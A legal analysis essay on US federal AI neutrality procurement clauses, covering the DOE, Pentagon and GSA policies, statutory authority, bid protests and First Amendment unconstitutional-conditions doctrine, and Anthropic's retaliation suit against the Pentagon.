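The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting staff, already makes a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" mandatory in new AI contracts. Vendors must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The department also expects independent testing, including comparisons of paired prompts and checks on whether a model's behaviour drifts over time. This is considerably more demanding than OMB's four basic documents.

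The letter's scope is unclear. It applies where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, but the instructions for the clause cover several kinds of service contract merely "involving AI systems". An engineering firm that uses an LLM for part of its work could fall outside the policy but still have a contract that contains the clause and requires the firm to impose it on every subcontractor. The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department has not yet decided how the policy should apply to research.

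The letter also defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and connects it with the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. Many developers had a close idea of fairness in mind when they tried to reduce stereotypes in their models. A vendor could reasonably ask how much of this work it can do before an official calls it DEI.

The Pentagon acted last. In an October 20 memo, John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, told purchasing staff that compliance with the order and OMB's memo is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates in Tenaglia's memo: a form for choosing the level of disclosure, wording for solicitations, and wording for the contract itself. Military offices can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. The same commercial model may therefore have to satisfy different wording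 at Energy, at the Army and through GSA, although all of it derives from the same two principles.

### What termination could cost on a $4 million order

Suppose an agency places a $4 million order under GSA's final clause and later terminates it for cause. Removing the model and moving the work to another system costs $1.6 million. The clause caps the vendor's share at 25% of the $4 million, so the vendor pays $1 million and the agency pays the other $600,000. If the total cost is $300,000, the vendor pays all of it. Under the March draft, the vendor would have owed the entire $1.6 million in the first case, as long as the costs were reasonable.

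The cap depends on the value of the order, not the price of the model. If the $4 million paid for a large case-management system that included a $200,000 chatbot, the vendor could still be billed up to $1 million, five times the chatbot's price. The cap covers only decommissioning costs. Under ordinary contract law, the agency might also claim other losses, such as the extra price of a replacement.

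A vendor is unlikely to have to pay this charge merely because its chatbot leans left or right. An agency can terminate for cause only if the vendor breaches the contract, and the final clause requires only reasonable efforts to provide factual, objective answers. The risk is greater if the agency has added its own neutrality term.

### Whether the president has the power to impose these terms

Trump's order relies on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and does not name a statute. The most likely one is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. It lets the president set purchasing policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, whose purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services.

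Courts have treated this as a real but often loose limit. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed President Jimmy Carter to withhold large contracts from companies that ignored his voluntary wage and price guidelines. The court required the policy to have a sufficiently close connection to economy or efficiency, and found one because lower prices would save the government money. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down an order by President Bill Clinton meant to stop contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

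Several appeals courts concluded that the Procurement Act probably did not authorise President Joe Biden to require that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19. One of their concerns was that he was using contracts to regulate public health and the contractors' workforce, when the Act is about how the government buys things. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but it withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the requirement.

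A neutrality term is easier to defend than the vaccine rule because it describes the product. An agency that buys an unreliable chatbot wastes money on the chatbot and on staff to check its answers. This reasoning supports requiring truth-seeking for almost every use. It supports requiring ideological neutrality where a model drafts policy papers or answers questions from the public, but hardly at all where the model only writes code. Trump's order contains no findings about cost, but it asserts that DEI threatens the reliability of AI, and a court as deferential as the one in *Kahn* might accept that.

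The words "developed in accordance with" could cause more trouble. Most vendors sell the government a version of the model they sell to others, so a rule about how they develop it also affects their other customers. The further a term extends beyond the agency's copy, the more it resembles the vaccine rule. Such a term also raises the separate constitutional question of how far a contract may restrict a company's speech.

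Palantir argued more narrowly that GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. Governmentwide purchasing regulations do normally come from the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, on which GSA sits with the Pentagon and NASA, but GSA can regulate its own contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) bases GSA's contract clauses on a provision of the Procurement Act, 40 U.S.C. 121(c), and the AI clause formally applies only to GSA's contracting. The clause has a wide effect because other agencies choose to buy through GSA, so Palantir's objection is stronger as a policy complaint than as a legal claim.

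### Whether GSA had to ask the public first

The general law on federal rulemaking exempts government contracts from its public comment requirement. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, however, an agency must usually publish a purchasing policy and accept comments for at least 30 days if the policy has a significant effect outside the agency or imposes significant costs on contractors. The agency can temporarily skip these steps in urgent circumstances.

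GSA would find it hard to argue that its AI clause is too minor for this law to apply. In the memo approving its 2026 deviations, GSA (2026) describes its acquisition regulation as having "a significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA", wording that closely follows the statute. GSA leaves formal rulemaking, with a full comment period, for later. Until then, a deviation can remain in force with no time limit.

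GSA has a better defence because it did ask for public comment. Its June 17 notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), gave the public 47 days to respond to the draft and mentioned a deviation as one possible next step. The March draft would have been much harder to defend, because GSA had planned to introduce it through a routine update of the Schedule.

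A vendor could still argue that the final text differs too much from the draft GSA published. Most of the differences help vendors, so vendors are unlikely to sue over them. The exception is the right to suspend a model at any time, which is broader than anything in the June draft.

Contracting officers may choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. If they add it, GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration," meaning the vendor must get something of value in return. A vendor with a current contract therefore has some bargaining power, at least until it wants an extension.

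### Where a vendor can protest or sue

The best time to object to a contract's terms is before bidding closes, because a bidder that notices an obvious defect and stays silent generally loses the right to challenge it later, under *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007). A company that wants the contract can complain to the agency, to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO is cheaper than the court and normally decides within 100 days, and a timely protest there usually stops the agency from awarding the contract in the meantime. GAO can only recommend a remedy, though agencies nearly always comply, while the court can issue an injunction.

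An agency carrying out an executive order must still follow the competition statutes, which let it restrict bidding only as far as its needs require. In *MVL USA v. United States* (2025), construction companies protested against solicitations that required agreements with labour unions under an executive order by President Biden. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the companies. The agencies had imposed the requirement because of the order, even though their own market research had indicated that it would reduce competition.

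This argument against Sample C is promising when the contract is a poor fit for it. If an agency is buying a coding assistant, a ban on "ideological judgments" may drive away bidders without improving the code. The agency could defend the ban much more easily if it were buying a chatbot to explain veterans' benefits to the public.

If a solicitation makes neutrality a material requirement, a losing bidder can also argue that the winner's model does not meet it. GAO or a judge would then review the agency's decision that, for example, Claude was neutral enough to buy. Either would probably defer to the agency if it had read the vendor's documents and recorded its reasons, which is one advantage of the paperwork OMB requires.

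Some of the companies most affected cannot file a bid protest. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), a seller of image-analysis software complained that an intelligence agency and its main contractor had failed to consider its product. The full Federal Circuit held that only actual or prospective bidders for the government contract could bring such a case. A model developer that reaches the government only through Palantir or a reseller therefore cannot protest either, even if the neutrality term forces it to change its model.

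A vendor that objects to a termination must follow the Contract Disputes Act. It can appeal the contracting officer's decision to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The government must then prove that the termination for cause was justified. If it can't, the termination is usually treated as one for convenience. The vendor then recovers its costs for the work done and does not have to pay the decommissioning costs, but it does not get the contract back.

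Suspension under GSA's final clause is harder to challenge because the government does not have to show that anything is wrong. A suspension could stop the income of a vendor that charges by use.

Trade associations and civil-liberties groups do not bid for contracts, so they would have to challenge OMB's memo or GSA's deviation in federal district court. Contractors and states successfully challenged Biden's vaccine rule there. The government would probably respond that disputes over contract terms belong in the Court of Federal Claims. A group like EPIC would also have to show that the memo or deviation injures it or its members. Nobody can sue to enforce Trump's order, including its instruction to give vendors latitude, because under its last section the order creates no legally enforceable right.

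## How far speech conditions in government contracts may go

Sample C may be an unconstitutional condition even if a statute authorises it, the agency follows every purchasing procedure, and the vendor chooses to sign. *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972) concerned a Texas college teacher who lost his job after criticising the college's governing board. The Supreme Court explained that the government can refuse someone a benefit for almost any reason, but not because of protected speech.

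The government's best reply is that it is only choosing what to buy. An agency that buys an encyclopedia can choose one without partisan entries, and the publishers it passes over can still print whatever they like. About two weeks after Trump signed the "woke AI" order, Hughes (2025) wrote in *Vast procurement powers of US on display* that the government may send a message through its spending, but that Trump was using that power to target specific types of speech. Under the Supreme Court's decisions, an agency has wide latitude to specify the product it receives, but much less to impose terms that affect what the vendor tells anyone else.

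### When a chatbot speaks for the agency

In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the religious group Summum wanted to put up a monument to its "Seven Aphorisms" in a Utah city park that already displayed the Ten Commandments. The Supreme Court unanimously let the city refuse. Private donors had given most of the park's monuments, but the city decided which ones to accept, and visitors would assume that a permanent monument in a public park expressed the city's views. *Walker*, the Texas licence-plate case, applied this reasoning to designs that private groups propose. To decide whether the government is speaking, courts now look mainly at the history of the medium, who the public thinks is speaking, and how closely the government controls the message.

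A chatbot on the Department of Veterans Affairs' website would fit this doctrine well. People would ask it about their benefits because they wanted the department's answer. If the department wrote the system prompt, limited the topics and tested the answers before launch, it could fairly claim to control the message. It could then tell the vendor to leave out praise or criticism of DEI, and the vendor would have no good reason to complain, because the message would be the department's.

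The Court has since become more careful with this doctrine. *Matal v. Tam* (2017) concerned an Asian-American rock band, The Slants, which could not register its name because federal law barred disparaging trademarks. The government argued that registered trademarks were its own speech. The Court disagreed because officials do not write trademarks or endorse what they express. It warned that the government could otherwise silence private speakers by putting its seal of approval on their speech, and added that *Walker* probably marks the outer limit of the doctrine.

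*Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022) is less favorable to agencies. Boston let private groups fly their flags outside City Hall and approved about 50 different ones over 12 years without refusing any, until it turned away a Christian flag. The Court treated the refusal as viewpoint discrimination against private speakers because the city had never exercised any real control over the flags, even though a City Hall flagpole looks like an obvious place for government speech. Officials don't review a chatbot's answers before they go out, and an agency that switches on a general-purpose assistant with the vendor's default settings has exercised little more control over those answers than Boston did over the flags.

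The government speech doctrine fits even less well when an assistant helps staff draft memos, because a draft that one employee reads is hardly a message to the public. The agency does not need the doctrine in that case, because it is choosing office equipment and can reject a tool that adds political content to budget tables.

The doctrine would also let an agency buy a chatbot that always takes the president's side, but Congress's yearly spending acts restrict this. They forbid agencies to spend money on unauthorised publicity or propaganda, which GAO interprets to cover purely partisan material. An agency therefore has a good reason to want a neutral chatbot for the public, whatever the merits of Trump's reasons.

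The government speech doctrine cannot cover the version of a model that the vendor sells to everyone else, because people who ask ChatGPT about affirmative action at home do not think the Department of Veterans Affairs is answering.

### Terms that define what the government pays for

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the government's strongest precedent for conditions on speech that is not its own. The rules for federal family-planning grants barred funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Doctors and clinics objected that this was viewpoint discrimination. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, because the government may pay for one activity and not another. The organisations could still discuss abortion with their own money if they kept that work physically and financially separate from the federal project.

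The Court was similarly permissive in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Congress had required public libraries that accepted federal subsidies for internet access to install filters against pornography. The filters also blocked many harmless pages, but adults could ask a librarian to switch them off, and a library that disliked filters could decline the subsidy. Four justices held that Congress could attach such limits to its funding. Two more agreed with the result for narrower reasons.

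Unlike *Rust*, this decision gives a government lawyer a basis to argue by analogy that a neutrality term may affect a vendor's whole product line. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that a library that took the discount for a single computer had to filter all of them, including those it had paid for itself. The argument has some merit but is not strong, because no opinion had a majority and the case was mostly about library patrons. Public libraries are government bodies, and their own First Amendment rights are doubtful.

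*Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the military-recruiter case, also concerned a funding condition, since universities that excluded recruiters could lose federal money. The Court upheld the condition because Congress could have directly ordered the schools to admit recruiters. That reasoning doesn't support a neutrality mandate on a private company's political answers, assuming those answers are speech, because a direct order would conflict with *Moody*. The government would therefore have to justify the mandate by its role as a buyer.

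### When public money supports private speech

When the government pays people to express their own views, it has less freedom to choose among those views, even within the programme it funds.

Congress created the Legal Services Corporation to fund lawyers for poor people, but barred those lawyers from arguing that a welfare law was invalid. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down this restriction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a legal-aid lawyer speaks for the client, often against the government, and cannot represent the client properly if forced to drop the best argument. The government argued that the restriction only defined its programme. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the government could not always rely on that defence, "lest the First Amendment be reduced to a simple semantic exercise".

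Arts funding is a harder case, because an agency cannot award grants for artistic merit without judging content. After a row over federally funded exhibitions, Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) to consider "general standards of decency" when it chose among applicants. The performance artist Karen Finley and three others sued. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld the provision because it only told the agency to consider decency and did not forbid any particular view. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would be different if the agency used its criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

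Such a case arose in 2025, when the NEA required applicants to certify that they would not use its money to "promote gender ideology". It then replaced the certification with a review in which its chair would consider the question for each project. Rhode Island Latino Arts and several theatre groups sued. In September 2025, Judge William Smith ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment because it counted one view of gender against applicants. He did not accept that the funded art was the government's own speech.

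The ruling has little bearing on an agency that buys a chatbot for its own use, because the agency is not paying to support the vendor's own expression. It matters more for federal grants that pay for AI. Suppose a legal-aid office uses a grant to build a chatbot for tenants and benefit claimants, on the condition that the chatbot never suggest a federal rule is unlawful. That restriction would be nearly the same as the one in *Velazquez*, except that it would apply to a chatbot instead of a lawyer. A university that uses federal money to give its students a general chatbot could make a similar argument.

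### Terms that reach beyond the programme

In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that barred public broadcasting stations from broadcasting editorials if they took federal grants. The ban failed because stations had no way to keep the federal money separate from their editorials. A station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialise at all, even with private money, and the law did not let it set up a separate operation to do so.

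The most important case for Sample C is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013). Congress funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, provided that they did not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups accepted the spending limit but challenged the policy requirement, partly because it could alienate the prostitutes they were trying to help and could require the groups to censor their speech at privately funded conferences.

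The Court ruled for the groups by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between terms that specify which activities the government will pay for and terms that use the funding as leverage over speech outside the programme. He admitted that the line is hard to draw, because an official can always redescribe a condition as part of the programme. But a group that must profess a belief as its own to get funding cannot consistently express a different view in its other work, so the requirement also affects its speech outside the programme.

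The government had suggested that the groups could speak freely through separate affiliates. Roberts replied that this would not help, because a group could not express its own views through an affiliate the public saw as separate, and it would look hypocritical if the public identified the two with each other. When the same parties came back in 2020, the Court held that foreign affiliates operating abroad had no First Amendment rights. A French or Chinese developer that trains its models at home probably could not claim those rights either, although its American reseller could sue over its own speech.

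Harvard's dispute with the Trump administration shows how a government demand for balance can go too far. In April 2025 the administration told the university to have an outside party audit its students and staff for "viewpoint diversity", and to recruit people until every department had enough of it. Harvard refused, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants, much of it for medical and scientific research. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025, in part because the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions, and the administration appealed that December. A cancer laboratory's grant has very little to do with the politics of the philosophy department, and an agency's coding assistant could have just as little to do with the politics of the same company's consumer chatbot.

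Applied to AI contracts and grants, these decisions give fairly clear answers at the extremes.

| Term | Nearest precedent | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on an agency's own website must leave out party politics | *Summum*, *Walker* | Lawful |
| The vendor must supply a government version with neutral settings | *Rust* | Lawful |
| A grant-funded legal-aid chatbot may not dispute a federal rule | *Velazquez* | Unlawful |
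| The vendor must remove political slant from every version it sells | *League of Women Voters*, *AOSI* | Unlawful |
| The vendor must declare that it opposes DEI | *AOSI* | Unlawful |

The decisions in this line are about grants and subsidies, which leaves some doubt about whether they apply to purchases. The government uses what it buys, so it has a more direct interest in how a product behaves than in how a grantee thinks. That supports giving it more freedom to set conditions on the product, but it is hard to see why that freedom should extend to the vendor's dealings with other customers.

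### Whether a vendor can keep two versions

Many contract clauses require neutrality from "the model" or "the LLM", and vendors usually sell much the same model to everybody. Such a clause is closer to *Rust* if a vendor can comply by changing only the government's copy, and closer to *League of Women Voters* if the vendor must also change the model it sells to others.

A vendor can often supply the government with a version of its model that differs from the one it sells to others. If a slant comes from the system prompt, the vendor can write a different prompt for the agency in an afternoon. If it comes from post-training, the vendor has to tune, test, host and maintain a second version, which costs more, but vendors have done comparable things. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which let agencies run its ordinary models in their own secure environment. Anthropic went further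 that June with Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material.

A slant from pre-training is the hardest to isolate, because no vendor will repeat pre-training for one agency. More tuning may reduce the slant afterwards. Unlike Sample C, Trump's order forbids only judgments that developers encode *intentionally*, which leaves out most of what a model absorbs from the web.

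If a contract treats a separate version as full compliance, a vendor that neutralises its consumer chatbot to save money has made a business decision. The vendor may object that a second version makes no commercial sense, so the clause will in practice change the chatbot that millions of people use. That effect could be real, and some officials may hope for it, but the legal argument is weaker than it sounds. In *Rust*, the Court accepted that clinics had to pay for separate premises and staff if they wanted to discuss abortion. The vendor has a much better case if the contract rejects separate versions, or if an official cites the consumer chatbot's answers as a breach.

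GSA's final clause could be read to cover a contractor's model as a whole or only the product delivered to the government. It requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM for factual accuracy, in the passage that Will reproduces, and training usually affects every customer. But Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the model. The clause also does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems. Those two provisions make most sense if the duty concerns the product delivered.

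The clause also requires the contractor to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. A vendor that uses the same model for the government and for consumers would have to report such a change even if it was meant for consumers. The vendor could still release the update, so the burden on its speech is small, though the agency might suspend the model in response to the report.

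The mandatory clause in the Energy Department's May 2026 letter begins by requiring contractors to "design, configure, operate, and maintain" their systems in line with the principles. This opening duty does not mention training, and a vendor could reasonably argue that a separately configured version satisfies it.

### What developers may not "intentionally encode"

The Energy Department's letter also repeats the sentence in Trump's order about what developers may not "intentionally encode". That sentence is the hardest in the order to limit to the government's copy of a model, because it restricts the developer, which might not be a party to the contract.

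Suppose a developer tells its consumer chatbot to use whatever pronouns a person prefers, but gives agencies a version without that instruction. On a narrow reading, the order covers only the version agencies buy, so the developer has complied. On a broader reading, the developer has not complied, because agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles and it deliberately built an ideological judgment into the consumer version.

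The order's preamble supports the narrow reading by stating that the government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace". Courts also prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem if the wording allows it. But vendors must follow their contracts, not the preamble, and if a contracting officer copies the sentence without the preamble, vendors have to guess which reading applies.

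The broad reading would probably be unconstitutional. It would make a company's eligibility depend on what it tells private customers through its own product, even if it offered the government a separate version. An official might treat the company's published principles as proof of intent. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe values that somebody could call ideological, and they apply well beyond the government's contracts. The government could describe its programme as "buying from developers who build only neutral models", but Kennedy and Roberts both rejected that kind of redefinition.

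On either reading, the developer could publish the pronoun instruction and rely on the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see, but that option is not available for Sample C.

### Whether naming DEI takes sides

The order forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its opening section calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and names no rival on the other side. A developer would compare this to the selective ban on insults in *R.A.V.*

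The government would emphasise the words "such as". On its face, the rule also excludes a chatbot built to argue that racial discrimination no longer exists, since that is a dogma too. The rule would look more even-handed than its preamble if agencies rejected such a chatbot as readily as a progressive one. But if they tested only for progressive slant, their enforcement record would be strong evidence against them. EPIC and its coalition partners warned GSA that letting the government use its own benchmarks made this kind of political misuse possible.

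I think the developer has the better argument about the order's text. But this matters less than it might seem, because a viewpoint-based rule can be lawful when the government is paying for its own programme. The rule upheld in *Rust* was plainly one-sided. It barred clinics from referring a woman for an abortion, even on request, but required them to refer pregnant patients for prenatal care. An agency may likewise decide that its own chatbot will not promote DEI to the public.

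Naming DEI weakens a clause more when the clause extends to the vendor's other products, or when the government is funding private speech, as the NEA does. Such clauses are already weak, and naming DEI makes them nearly impossible to defend. Deleting the word, as OMB did in its memo, would not make a clause defensible if it regulates the model everyone else uses.

### The contractor DEI orders

The closest litigation over federal contracts concerns vendors' own diversity programmes. On January 21, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law. A month later Judge Adam Abelson, in Baltimore, blocked the requirement nationwide. According to the law firm BCLP, two of his reasons were that the certification covered all of a contractor's DEI programmes, not only federally funded ones, and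 that the order's enforcement provision contained no similar threat against organisations that promote anti-DEI principles. Littler, an employment law firm, quotes Abelson as writing that pro-DEI views were ones "the government wishes to punish".

Other judges disagreed with each other. In April 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in Chicago, barred the Labor Department from requiring the certificate from any contractor or grantee. In May a judge in Washington rejected all the claims in a similar lawsuit, some for lack of standing and others because they were unlikely to succeed, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Court Declines to Block DEI Executive Orders* (2025). By then an appeals court had suspended Abelson's injunction, but Abelson repeated his view of the First Amendment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Amendment and the Trump Administration's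 Anti-DEI Executive Orders* (2025) recounts. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit set the injunction aside, reasoning that the certificate only required compliance with discrimination law, which nobody has a First Amendment right to break.

Trump signed a second order for contractors on March 26, 2026. It bars "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and makes contractors certify their compliance in writing. A contractor that breaks the rule can lose its contracts and face an investigation under the False Claims Act. GSA put the order into effect through class deviations, a shortcut it later used for the AI clause. Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners sued in April. In a brief by the legal group Democracy Forward (2026), they argued that the order discriminates based on the content of speech and imposes unconstitutional conditions.

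The case went to Abelson, and this time he refused an injunction. His October 14 ruling read the order as covering only "conduct that is already prohibited by federal law", namely intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Democracy Forward called the decision reassuring for contractors and said Abelson had confirmed that the order covers only a contractor's work on the contract containing the language, although that is the losing side's description of the ruling.

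The refusal was a preliminary decision, and the lawsuit continues. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, themselves federal contractors, have a separate case in the same court. They want the judge to throw out the agencies' implementation of the order altogether, according to Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*. The government has asked the court to dismiss that case, which was still pending in mid-October.

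An agency defending an AI neutrality clause will cite Abelson's ruling, but his main reason does not apply to such a clause. Racial discrimination in hiring is illegal, so the government could forbid it with or without a contract, much as Congress could have ordered law schools to allow military recruiters on campus. No federal law prohibits a chatbot from praising diversity programmes, so a contractor that must stop its chatbots from doing so everywhere is giving up speech it has a right to.

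The ruling is more useful as a guide to tactics. A vendor that challenges a vague clause before anyone has enforced it invites the court to read the clause narrowly and uphold it. If the judge holds that a neutrality term covers only the version delivered under one contract, the vendor gets most of what it wanted despite losing the motion. A vendor that waits until an official objects to its consumer chatbot would have better evidence, but it may have lost the contract by then.

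### Sample C in a broad and a narrow wording

Sample C bars "ideological judgments" in "a model that the government purchases". Since other people purchase the same model, an agency could draft the clause in either of these ways:

- Broad: "The contractor shall not encode ideological judgments, such as DEI, in any model of which it supplies a version to the government."
- Narrow: "When the version delivered under this contract answers the public's questions about veterans' benefits, it shall not volunteer opinions on parties, candidates or ideologies. The contractor may supply any other version to any other customer."

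The broad wording probably imposes an unconstitutional condition. A vendor that supplies a neutral government version still breaches the clause if its consumer version has a deliberate slant, so the clause regulates speech that the government neither buys nor uses. Under *Moody*, the government could not impose that rule directly, so it cannot rely on *FAIR*. Because the clause names DEI, the vendor can also claim viewpoint discrimination. The government's best hope is that a judge will read the clause to cover only the delivered version, though the words "any model" make that difficult.

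This conclusion depends on treating the model's answers as someone's protected speech. If a court held that they were not, the broad clause would look more like requiring a carmaker to put better brakes in all its cars.

The broad clause also lacks an exception for judgments that a user requests, so an official who asked for the best case for a diversity programme, perhaps to prepare a rebuttal, might get a refusal. The clause is probably still constitutional as a limit on the agency's own copy of the model, because the government is allowed to buy a worse tool than it needs.

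The narrow wording should survive a court challenge because it covers one product and one task, and the department has a good reason to keep party politics out of that task. If the chatbot answers in the department's name, its answers are probably also government speech. Even if a court disagreed because officials had not controlled the answers closely enough, *Rust* would still support the clause, since the vendor remains free to sell models with any political slant to anyone else.

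Sample C as originally worded falls between the two, and a court that wanted to uphold it could read "a model that the government purchases" as meaning only the purchased copy. A vendor should not have to rely on that reading, so before signing it should ask for something like the last sentence of the narrow version. An agency that wants only a neutral chatbot would give up nothing by agreeing.

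## When exclusion from contracts becomes unlawful punishment

A vendor that cannot persuade an agency to narrow Sample C can refuse to sign it. The agency will then buy from somebody else, and unless the clause is itself an unconstitutional condition, the vendor has lost only a sale. The First Amendment matters again if officials then punish the vendor for its views, for instance by cancelling its other contracts or barring it from new ones. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic.

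### What contractors can say without losing their work

Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised its governing board in public. The board ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work because of their speech, much as it protects public employees.

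The protection is limited. If the speech concerns a public matter, a judge weighs it against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lawyers call this the *Pickering* balance, after a 1968 case about a teacher who criticised his school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. A county can drop a contractor whose outbursts disrupt rubbish collection, but not one who merely embarrasses its board.

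The Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day. Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies and called them in turn. According to O'Hare, the city removed it from the list because its owner refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that a city may not do this unless political loyalty is a reasonable requirement for the job, which would be hard to show for towing. By the same logic, an agency may consider whether its chatbot favours a party, but not how the vendor's executives vote.

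In *Umbehr*, the Court did not decide whether the rule protects a bidder that has never worked for the government, and appeals courts have since disagreed on that question. The uncertainty could affect new AI companies.

To win a retaliation claim, a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took adverse action serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the action. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials can nearly always give another reason for what they did. Many courts therefore ask only whether speech was a substantial motive. If it was, the government must show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it lawfully could have.

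### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the federal trial court for northern California, set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

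That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon maintained that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military operations.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

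The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that "we are very close here".

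Officials described the company as ideological while they were excluding it, although nobody in this dispute complained that Claude's answers favoured a political party. A vendor that refuses a neutrality term could easily be described and excluded in the same way.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers purchases for national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use before Lin, as well as Trump's ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under that law can take its case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days.

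Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

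| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's instruction to contractors, designation under section 3252 | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, for lack of causation |
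| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Not violated, because it could respond afterwards |

The two readings can both be right, since Congress defined the risk differently in each statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts interpreted the same social media post by Hegseth and the same negotiations.

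### Why Lin found retaliation

The government told Lin that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. She disagreed, because Amodei had spent weeks arguing publicly about how far the military should rely on AI. She cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that pressure on a group's business relationships has nothing to do with speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

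Lin relied on the officials' own words as evidence of causation. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the argument became public, although Anthropic had restricted military uses for two years and held a top-secret clearance.

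The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term in silence. Lin thought the refusal might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why civilian agencies had to stop or why a contractor could not use Claude in its private business. She concluded that the officials had gone so far beyond ending a contract that they were acting as regulators, so the *Pickering* balance did not apply. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too.

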